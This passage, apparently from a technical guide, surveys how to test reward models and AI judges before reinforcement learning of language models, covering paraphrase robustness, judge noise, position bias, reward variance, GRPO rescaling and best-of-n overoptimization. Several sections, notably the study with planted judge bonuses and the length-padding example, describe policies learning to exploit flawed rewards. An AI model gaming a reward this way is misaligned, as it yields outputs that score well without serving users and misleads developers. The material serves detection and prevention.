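| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original text in every category but raised it on the changed text in three of the four. Most of the improvement was on text changed in ways other than paraphrasing. In difficult chat and reasoning, paraphrases lowered accuracy about as much as before, although paraphrasing was the only kind of change in the training data.

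The more robust reward model was probably the better choice, although the standard model had higher ordinary accuracy. Wu and colleagues used each reward to choose the best of 64 outputs from the same initial model, and they also fine-tuned that model on outputs chosen this way. The outputs obtained with the more robust reward won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with the standard one.

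This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases, so the penalty may have moved the reward towards that model's preferences. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the win rates were 58% and 57% for best-of-64 on two sets of prompts, and 52% for the fine-tuned models. Each figure comes from 100 to 250 comparisons, so 52% is indistinguishable from an even split. Fine-tuning was the only one of the three settings that involved training a policy, and none of the experiments used reinforcement learning.

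*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the benchmark to compare a standard reward model with two others trained for robustness, built on several Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 models.

### Similar questions with different answers

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, tested the opposite ability, noticing a small change that matters. Their test, Contrast Instructions, pairs similar prompts that need different answers. For example, one pair has a question about the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and another about those in additive models (red, green and blue). The pairs come from four datasets, covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing.

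Two measures of consistency use pairs of questions, each with its own answer. Response consistency is how often the reward scores a question's own answer higher than the other question's answer. Instruction consistency is how often the reward scores an answer higher with its own question than with the other one.

| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | 50.0% |
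| Reward models based on LLaMA-7B | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| People (three of the researchers, 100 examples) | 82.8% | 81.7% |

The second measure is not a fair test of a reward model trained on comparisons, because it depends on the arbitrary offsets between prompts. A model that ranks outputs perfectly within every prompt could still score 50%. But response consistency compares two answers to the same question, which is what a reward model is trained to do, so a score of 53.6% is a real failure.

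To see whether this affects training, Shen and colleagues used PPO to train two LLaMA-7B policies on Stack Exchange questions. One used a standard reward model, and the other used a reward model fine-tuned further on examples in the Contrast Instructions format. Across the four datasets, this kind of fine-tuning raised response consistency to 64.2%, while ordinary accuracy rose only slightly, from 75.6% to 76.6%.

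| Measure of the trained policy | Standard reward | More consistent reward |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, one turn (GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10) | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 2.39 | 3.18 |
| Usefulness, rated by people | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Relevance, rated by people | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Factuality, rated by people | 49.1% | 50.0% |

The gain in usefulness was statistically significant and would have been hard to predict from ordinary accuracy. However, the comparison used only one policy per reward, and the more consistent reward was trained on extra examples, so consistency may not fully explain the gain. The models are also very weak by current standards. The results are best read as an early sign that consistency can affect the trained policy, and the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger models.

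### When a stable ranking is a fault

Xu, Dong and colleagues at Salesforce took the idea further in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) by removing the question altogether. They studied reward models that estimate whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. They had a policy write 4 to 32 solutions per problem, then scored the solutions before and after changing the reward model's input. Of the changes they tried, removing the question consistently changed the ranking least, while removing the first half of each solution changed it much more.

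They then used the scores for best-of-n. The figures are the average percentage of problems solved on four mathematics benchmarks.

| What the reward model saw | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best-of-16 | Llama-3.2-1B, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

When the question was removed, the reward models kept about 80% of the gain from selection in the first case and about 70% in the second. A high rank correlation here means that the reward hardly used the question, whereas in an agreement check between two rewards it counts in the candidate's favour.

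Part of this has a more innocent explanation. A full solution usually repeats the numbers from the question, and an arithmetic slip is visible without the question. If all the solutions set up the problem correctly, a reward can rank them well by checking the working alone. The reward models also used the question when one was present, since a wrong question removed the whole gain for Llama-3.2-1B. When Xu and colleagues changed the numbers in a question, the scores changed even more, especially on GSM8K, a set of school problems. They describe these changes as errors, but a solution to the old problem should lose points when the problem changes.

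A reward may fail to penalize outputs that are sound but answer a different question. In the apple problem, "12 − 5 = 7" and "13 − 5 = 8" are both correct as arithmetic, whatever the question. A reward based only on the working would score them equally, and a policy could learn to replace hard problems with easier ones. Testing for this requires pairs of outputs that can be ranked only by reading the question, which Contrast Instructions provides. A high correlation on ordinary outputs doesn't show whether the reward would score an answer to the wrong question lower.

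### Judges that change their minds

Most learned reward models give the same text the same score every time. An AI judge that samples its answer may not, so the simplest consistency test is to have it score the same text twice. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) generated eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, score every response 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

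Kendall's W measures agreement among the 16 scorings. It is 1 if they all rank the eight responses identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.614. For m scorings, the average Spearman correlation between pairs is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), or about 0.59 here. So if a developer ran this judge twice on the same eight responses, the two rankings would typically agree only moderately. In the worst cases, the same response received very different scores, such as 2 and 10.

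Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9. W also depends partly on the responses. If all eight are about equally good, even a careful judge will rank them differently each time, which lowers W. GRPO makes this worse because its rescaling enlarges small differences, including pure noise.

A single bad score can also affect the other outputs in its group. Suppose four answers deserve the scores below, but the judge mistakenly gives the third a 2.

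| Answer | Correct score | GRPO weight | Score with one error | GRPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | +1.41 | 8 | +0.99 |
| Second | 7 | 0 | 7 | +0.55 |
| Third | 7 | 0 | 2 | −1.65 |
| Fourth | 6 | −1.41 | 6 | +0.11 |

The fourth answer is the worst of the group, and the error makes it slightly more likely instead of much less likely.

Scoring each response several times and taking the most common score reduces the noise, but the benefit in training was modest. Patel and colleagues tried this with MaxRL, a relative of GRPO that divides by the group's mean score instead of its standard deviation. The trained policy's win rate against the untrained one was 53.2% with one score per response and 54.6% with 16, then dipped with 32. Their own method compares the group separately at each score threshold, which reduces the effect of a single outlying score, and it reached 57.2% with one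 score per response. A developer should therefore measure the judge's noise under the sampling settings planned for training, because a screen that combines 16 scores will make the judge look steadier than it will be when the policy trains on one.

Judges that compare two outputs can also favour a position. The test is to show each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in this way:

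| Choice | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same output in both orders | 70 |
| Whichever output came first | 24 |
| Whichever output came second | 6 |

The judge has no stable preference on 30 pairs. Random wavering alone would split these about evenly, so the 24 to 6 split points to a bias towards the first position. Asking in both orders and treating a contradiction as a tie removes most of the bias, but requires twice as many judgments.

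### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Many judges now write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so we can check their reasons as well as their verdicts. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The judge correctly picks the kinder response, but does so because it has bullet points. A policy trained on this judge might learn to write bullet points.

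The table compares two judges with nearly identical accuracy, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, on three benchmarks. Its last three rows show how often a correct verdict came with reasons that missed the real difference between the responses.

| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% |
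| Wrong reasons on HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Wrong reasons on RewardBench 2 | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| Wrong reasons on PPE-Preference | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Lai, Huang and colleagues then used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy kept improving on a mix of mathematics, science, coding and general benchmarks, but its average score collapsed with RRM-32B.

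Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. On HelpSteer3, this training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding the judge only when both its verdict and its reasons were right raised accuracy to 76.3% and reduced that share to 29.2%. The policy trained with this judge averaged 61.7 across the benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge.

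Over seven judges, accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policies, while the share of cases with both the right verdict and the right reasons correlated very strongly. But the contrast depends a good deal on RRM-32B. Recalculating from the published results for the other six judges narrows the gap:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, seven judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Verdict and reasons, seven judges | Verdict and reasons, without RRM-32B |
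|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Checking the reasons still predicts better on all three benchmarks, but with six related judges, the difference between 0.81 and 0.90 is weak evidence. The stronger argument for the check is that it flagged RRM-32B, while accuracy did not.

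The reference reasons are another weak point. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote them, or for HelpSteer3 merged them from human reviews, and it also decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. It had the best result of any model tested, with 5.6% wrong reasons on HelpSteer3, so the measure may partly favor judges that reason like Gemini. Lai, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a preference can have several valid justifications, but reply that other strong models also did well. OpenAI's GPT-5 in thinking mode, for example, had only 11.7% wrong reasons on the same benchmark.

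The judge's written reason may also differ from what decided the verdict. The developer can test this by editing the response. If the written reason for choosing a response is its bullet points, rewriting that response as a paragraph should reverse the verdict. If the verdict doesn't change, the bullet points mattered less than the written reason suggested.

### A test set to build

About 200 prompts from the planned training data, each with two outputs from the initial policy, are enough to start with. With 200 pairs, a reversal rate of 10% is accurate to about four percentage points. Rescoring should come first, because the reversal rates for the other harmless changes need to stay close to its rate. That rate is zero for a reward model that always gives the same text the same score. Ties should count as half, as in an agreement check.

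| Test | Result that counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| Score every output again, several times | Scores for one output vary about as much as scores for different outputs |
| Show a comparing judge each pair in both orders | It often picks the same position twice |
| Paraphrase both outputs at the same length | Rankings reverse clearly more often than on rescoring |
| Exchange the formatting of the two outputs | The higher score moves with the formatting |
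| Add a correct answer to a nearly identical question | It scores as high as the correct answer to the question asked |
| Repeat the previous test without the question | The right answer still wins, so something else gives it away and the pair is useless |
| Change a number in the question so that a different output is correct | The output that used to be correct still scores higher |
| Read a judge's reasons for 50 correct verdicts, and edit out any trivial feature they cite | The verdict reverses |

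## Checking that the policy can learn from the reward

A reward can agree with the reference, ignore harmless changes and still train a policy slowly. GRPO learns nothing from tied outputs, and near-ties can cause trouble too. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy doesn't detect this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. They instead measure reward variance, the average squared difference between an output's score and the mean score for its prompt, over outputs from the current policy.

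### Why a narrow spread slows training

Suppose a policy answers a prompt with one of four outputs and has one adjustable number, a logit, for each. Raising a logit makes its output more likely. All four outputs start with a probability of 0.25. Policy gradient training, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, changes each logit in proportion to

probability of the output × (its score − the mean score)

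The table shows the first step for three invented rewards, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no drift penalty.

| | True quality | Wide reward | Narrow reward | Wide reward with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output W | 8 | 8 | 5.3 | 8 |
| Output X | 6 | 6 | 5.1 | 4 |
| Output Y | 4 | 4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| Output Z | 2 | 2 | 4.7 | 2 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |
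| Push on W's logit | | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| Length of the gradient | | 1.12 | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| Gain in average quality | | 0.125 | 0.0125 | 0.100 |

The wide and narrow rewards rank the outputs identically, but the narrow reward's gaps are a tenth as large, so its first update is also a tenth as large. The third reward puts X and Y in the wrong order but still improves quality eight times as much as the narrow reward does.

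The general argument has the same form. If variance is low, every output that the policy is likely to write scores close to the mean, so the second factor in the product is small. Outputs with unusual scores must be rare, so the first factor is small for them. Razin and colleagues also prove that a gradient that starts small for this reason can't grow quickly. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. For a policy with a separate logit for each output, as in the example, the minimum grows faster, in inverse proportion to the standard deviation.

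A perfectly accurate reward can make training arbitrarily slow, because accuracy puts no lower limit on the gaps between scores. The proof compares such a reward with a faster one that ranks nearly every pair incorrectly but scores one good output far above the rest. The theorem doesn't imply that inaccurate rewards are usually better, and high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress in true quality.

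The developer could make the narrow reward train exactly like the wide one by multiplying the learning rate by ten and dividing β by ten. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) reports that a wider spread within prompts acted as a higher learning rate in real runs, and the researchers repeated some runs with a separate scale for each reward model. But no single learning rate helps if a reward separates outputs well on some prompts and barely at all on others.

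### What rescaling within a group changes

Some algorithms make this correction separately for each prompt:

| Algorithm | Weight of an output | Effect of halving every gap on one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) | Score minus the mean of the other outputs | Halves the update |
| Dr. GRPO | Score minus the group mean | Halves the update |
| GRPO | Score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation | None |
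| DAPO | Same as GRPO, but replaces groups with no spread | None |

PPO doesn't need a group of outputs. Many implementations rescale across a whole batch, which leaves differences in spread between prompts in place.

Under GRPO, the wide and narrow rewards give the four outputs the same weights (+1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34), so the first step improves quality by 0.056 with either. The reward with the error improves it by 0.045. Rescaling therefore removes the advantage that the reward with the error had over the narrow one.

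Rescaling can't create a difference where there is none, and low variance still matters when differences are rare. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) derive the update for rewards that mark answers right or wrong. If k of G answers are correct, the GRPO update equals the standard deviation of the marks, √(k(G − k))/G, times a direction pointing from the wrong answers towards the right ones. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the multiplier is the variance.

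| Correct answers out of 8 | Multiplier with division (GRPO) | Multiplier without division (Dr. GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, criticises the division for giving too much weight to prompts where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. GRPO gives these prompts relatively more weight than Dr. GRPO does, although prompts with an even split of successes and failures still have the largest multiplier. The extra weight may help on hard problems. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. Each prompt in the simulation had its own one-parameter policy, so the result is weak evidence of how a language model would generalise.

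Division also makes noise more damaging. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two outputs, division keeps only the sign of the difference, so scores of 5.001 and 5.000 have the same effect as scores of 9 and 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum error for the estimated gradient that is inversely proportional to the reward variance. In the experiments in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved results with noisy, finely graded scores but made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong marks. A narrow spread of scores is therefore a problem for both kinds of algorithm, because the update is weak without division and may be mostly noise with it.

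### What happened with real reward models

Razin and colleagues tested their argument on Pythia-2.8B, an openly available language model that they first fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward and trained five candidate reward models on its preferences. The candidates differed in the share of their training prompts that came with outputs from the policy, which ranged from 100% to 0%. The remaining prompts came with outputs from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset of responses by other models.

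Razin and colleagues made a sixth candidate by multiplying the gold reward by 0.001 on half the prompts. This preserved every ranking, so the candidate was perfectly accurate, but it had low variance.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
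| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Policies were trained on each reward with RLOO, using 8,284 prompts, two outputs per prompt and three runs per reward. Training on the perfectly accurate candidate raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on a candidate even raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward directly. With longer training, the gold reward stopped rising sooner under the candidates than under direct training and sometimes fell, so the advantage applies only to short runs.

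The perfectly accurate candidate is an extreme case, since a policy trained with RLOO could learn almost nothing from half of the prompts. It shows that a reward model can be perfectly accurate and still have a serious fault, but not how often real reward models have that fault.

The correlations with improvement are also less impressive than the headline result. This table gives each measure's Pearson correlation with the increase in the gold reward after one epoch, across six rewards in each setting. The last column averages variance with accuracy on both kinds of output.

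| Setting | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different rescaling of rewards | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

With only six rewards, even the correlation of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.98. Variance alone was a weak predictor in the other four settings. The combined measure did well in four of the five settings, and Razin and colleagues suggest that it failed in the third because those reward models all had similar variances.

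Variance correlated far more strongly with the increase in the training reward (0.98 for Pythia-2.8B), partly because the same change in the policy increases the reward more when the scores for a prompt's outputs are more spread out.

### The best reward depends on the policy

A reward's variance depends on which outputs the policy writes. Razin and colleagues prove that which of two rewards is better can depend on the initial policy. They then trained six policies on four publicly available reward models. The figures are increases in the gold reward, measured in standard deviations of its scores over the initial policy's outputs.

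| Initial policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
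| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Each of three reward models came first for at least one policy, although the lead was within the variation between runs for the first and last policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and the lowest accuracy for all six policies, and it never came first. A developer who chose by variance alone would have picked the worst reward model for four of the six policies.

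The GRPO runs fit the point about rescaling. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance, GRM-Gemma-2-2B, did best (0.131, against 0.067 to 0.101 for the others). Razin and colleagues apparently sampled two outputs per prompt here too. If so, standard GRPO would have used only which output scored higher, not by how much.

RewardBench 2, a later benchmark, found that it also matters whether the reward model and the policy come from the same model family.

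Even when the spread in rewards is accurate, it can send a policy in the wrong direction for a while. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows how a mediocre output can draw a policy away from the best one. Suppose the best output scores 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre output scores 0.8 and has a probability of 20%, and everything else scores −1. The mean is −0.62, so the push on the mediocre output's logit is 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, compared with 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best output. The policy moves towards the mediocre output first and may stay there for a long time. Scoring the mediocre output too low would be an error, but training would reach the best output sooner.

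Developers often add partial credit so that outputs on hard prompts receive different rewards, but this can affect which constraints the policy learns. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that had two formatting constraints. When the policy already met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only outputs that met both could teach both. In other cases, partial credit worked when the stricter reward failed, so neither choice is always safer.

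Shang and colleagues also adjusted accuracy to take the policy into account. Their measure doesn't count a ranking error if the worse outputs still score below the policy's average, because training makes such outputs less likely. They tested it with 13 reward models and four policies. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

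### SEAM: removing prompts that the reward model misjudges

An earlier method, SEAM, checked for mismatches between a reward model and a policy one prompt at a time. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built ten policies and ten reward models of increasing quality from LLaMa2-7B, using questions from Stack Exchange, then used PPO to train the policies against the reward models. Beyond a certain point, a better reward model or initial policy no longer improved the final policy.

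To find out why, they collected answers to 1,000 questions from two of the policies. The best reward model did well on ordinary test data but disagreed with human annotators on about 40% of the answer pairs (the abstract gives 35%). Using a base model ten times larger did not reduce the disagreement. Removing the questions where the reward model and the annotators disagreed improved the trained policy, but finding those questions required human labels.

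SEAM replaces the human labels with outputs that are worse by construction. For each question, it adds up

probability that the policy writes the bad output × amount by which the reward model scores it above a good answer

An output that the reward model correctly scores lower adds nothing. Lu and colleagues tried three sources of bad outputs, with 30 per question:

- SEAM-Contrast takes good answers to similar but different questions, as in the Contrast Instructions test.
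- SEAM-GPT has GPT-4 write answers with factual errors, misunderstandings or irrelevant material.
- SEAM-Adv alters text automatically until the reward model prefers it to the good answer.

Lu and colleagues used each variant to remove the worst 20% of the training questions, then trained with PPO and had GPT-4 grade the results. They report an improvement of 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. SEAM-GPT worked best and SEAM-Adv worst. The altered texts in SEAM-Adv could reliably fool the reward model, but the policy was extremely unlikely to generate them. In a separate test, results improved as the filter removed up to about 40% of the questions, then declined when it removed more.

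The published formula, however, reverses the weighting in the definition. To avoid penalising long outputs, Lu and colleagues replaced the probability with the average log-probability per token, which is negative, and removed the questions with the lowest totals. A misjudgement of 2 points then contributes −2 if the log-probability is −1, but −10 if it is −5, so an error counts more against the question when the policy is less likely to write the bad output. If the code follows the formula, the benefit probably came from finding large misjudgements and not from weighting them by the policy's behaviour. GPT-4 also both wrote the bad answers for the most successful variant and graded the trained policies.

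A limited search found no later test of SEAM. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) also selects prompts, favouring those on which a reward model's predicted preferences between sampled responses vary most. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the top 10% of prompts gave a better model than the best checkpoint from training on all of them, which was reached after about 64% of the data. The experiment used preference optimisation, which trains directly on labelled pairs, so it does not show that the same selection would help PPO or GRPO.

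### Measuring the spread before training

A developer can measure the spread of rewards with outputs from the initial policy and no labels. Razin and colleagues used 500 training prompts and sampled ten outputs for each at temperature 1. The developer should score the policy's outputs with the exact reward planned for training, then compute the variance of the scores for each prompt and the share of prompts on which every output gets the same score.

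That share depends on the group size. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all G attempts in a group get the same mark with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each problem.

| Outputs per prompt | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no spread | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

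The model solved about 11% of the problems either every time or never, so these problems had no spread at any group size. The developer should measure the share of prompts with no spread at the group size planned for training, and replace prompts that almost never give a mixed result.

Comparing variances requires putting the candidates on one scale, since doubling a reward's scores quadruples its variance. Razin and colleagues divided each reward by its standard deviation over all 5,000 outputs. On that scale, the average variance within prompts is really the share of the total variation that occurs within prompts, so it also depends on the arbitrary offsets between prompts. For example, two candidates might have identical gaps within prompts, with a variance of 1, but differ in how much their prompt means vary:

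| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within prompts | 1 | 1 |
| Variance between prompt means | 1 | 4 |
| Variance within prompts after rescaling | 0.5 | 0.2 |

This difference matters if training will rescale rewards in the same way and use RLOO, but GRPO would treat the two candidates identically. Dividing each reward by the square root of its average within-prompt variance is a better way to compare the rewards themselves. Every candidate then has an average within-prompt variance of 1, and the distribution of that variance across prompts shows the difference. The artificial reward with the 0.001 multiplier would have almost no variance on half the prompts and an average variance of about 2 on the rest.

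Next, the developer needs to know how much of the spread is noise. For a judge whose scores change from one run to the next, scoring the same outputs several times gives the noise variance, which can then be subtracted:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of single scores within prompts | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Variance when the judge rescores one output | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Variance that remains | 0.8 | 0.5 |
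| Stable share of the spread | 80% | 25% |

Judge 2's scores are spread twice as widely across the outputs as Judge 1's, but Judge 1 provides more usable signal. For a reward model that always gives the same output the same score, scoring paraphrases of the same length can replace rescoring.

Raising variance is therefore a poor goal in itself. *ReDit* (2025), citing the theory of Razin and colleagues, adds random noise to right-or-wrong rewards and reports faster training and better models. Whatever caused those gains, the noise contains no information about which output is better, so it would raise a candidate's measured variance without making the candidate a better choice.

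Low variance can also be harmless. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) found a variance of 0.10 for several rubric scores combined into one, and 0.18 to 0.20 for separate categories such as completeness and instruction following. The paper treats the lower figure as a weaker training signal. But averaging two unrelated scores with equal variance halves the variance even if both are accurate, and it also reduces their noise. GRPO's rescaling would undo the reduction in scale.

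A candidate reward whose scores have a stable spread can still reward the wrong thing, as the length bonus does, so the last step is to compare its scores with a trusted reference. In the four-output example, the quality gained in the first training step is proportional to the covariance between the candidate's scores and true quality, which is their correlation times both standard deviations. A developer using RLOO or Dr. GRPO should therefore compare candidates by their covariance with the reference within prompts, at the scale planned for training. GRPO's rescaling removes the candidate's standard deviation, so a developer using it needs only the correlation within prompts and the share of prompts that have no spread.

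## Searching for bad outputs that score well

The checks on a reward's spread and its agreement with a reference cover outputs that the policy produces before training. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including some that were initially too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. The length bonus passed the earlier checks because its worst mistakes are on padded answers, which the initial policy almost never produces.

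A flaw in a reward function can stay hidden long after training starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in an AI judge. The judge graded each output as usual, then added a bonus of 0.5 if the output had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B in eight such settings. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of them, starting between steps 68 and 478, and never did in the other two. Anyone who inspected the policy's outputs only during the first 60 steps would have missed all six cases.

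How soon a flaw surfaced depended on how its feature related to good work. Wang and colleagues computed an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if successful outputs have the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. The three flaws with ratios above 0.9 surfaced between steps 68 and 116, while the three with lower ratios took between 301 and 478 steps. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a policy that is learning to do the task well picks up features of good outputs and is less likely to try features that usually accompany bad ones.

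Flaws that policies discovered late still did damage. The policy that took 478 steps to discover a bonus for self-praise finished training with a score of 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without the planted flaw.

### Best-of-n as a rehearsal

Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, imitates some of the pressure of training without changing the policy. A rehearsal has five steps:

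1. Take a few hundred prompts from the planned training data and sample N outputs for each (64, for example) at the training temperature.
2. Score every output with the candidate reward.
3. Score them again with a judge that did not learn from the same data as the candidate.
4. For n = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to N, compute the average score that the best-of-n output gets from the candidate and from the judge.
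5. Read the outputs that the candidate scores highest, starting with those that the judge scores low.

The candidate's average score always rises with n because a larger group has a higher maximum, so the judge's average is the one that shows whether the outputs are improving. If the judge's average levels off or falls, choosing from larger groups by the candidate's score no longer improves the outputs.

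Step 4 can reuse the same outputs for every n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used an estimator that averages over all possible groups of n. If a prompt's N outputs are sorted from lowest to highest candidate score, the output in position i has the highest score in a random group of n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the four answers from the length-bonus example and n = 2, answer A wins in three of the six possible pairs, answer B in two and answer C in one. The average true quality of the winners is (3 × 8 + 2 × 6 + 5)/6 ≈ 6.8, compared with 5.5 for a random answer.

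The amount of selection has a simple formula. Suppose that no two outputs tie, and let u be the share of the policy's outputs that score below a given one. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of that output by nuⁿ⁻¹, so the top outputs become almost n times as likely. The average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs is the KL divergence from the initial policy:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

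Best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats. The divergence grows with the logarithm of n, the number of outputs sampled, so each further nat requires almost three times as many outputs.

The formula overstates the divergence when rewards tie. If a pass/fail reward passes half of the policy's outputs, best-of-16 almost always finds a passing output, but the reward can't distinguish between the outputs that pass. The true divergence is about log 2, or 0.69 nats, and sampling more outputs can't raise it above log 2.

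A more serious limit is that best-of-n can only select what the policy already writes. In the length-bonus example, the initial policy writes the 1,110-word padded answer once in four million outputs. Best-of-16 on the four ordinary answers picks A 99% of the time and raises average quality to almost 8, so the reward would pass the rehearsal and then ruin the policy in a long training run. Even sampling 1,000 outputs for each of 500 such prompts gives only about a 12% chance of seeing a padded answer.

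A rehearsal can therefore reveal errors in a reward but can't rule them out. If the judge's score already falls at n = 16, the candidate reward has errors on outputs that the initial policy readily produces. Even if the score rises all the way to n = 64, the reward may still have errors on rarer outputs.

### How quality changes as selection grows

Gao and colleagues made the standard measurements of this effect with GPT-3 models, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They trained candidate reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's choices between outputs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each candidate, once with best-of-n and once with PPO.

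In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the change in the gold reward:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the candidate's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The following table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and gives quality in standard deviations of the gold reward.

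| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
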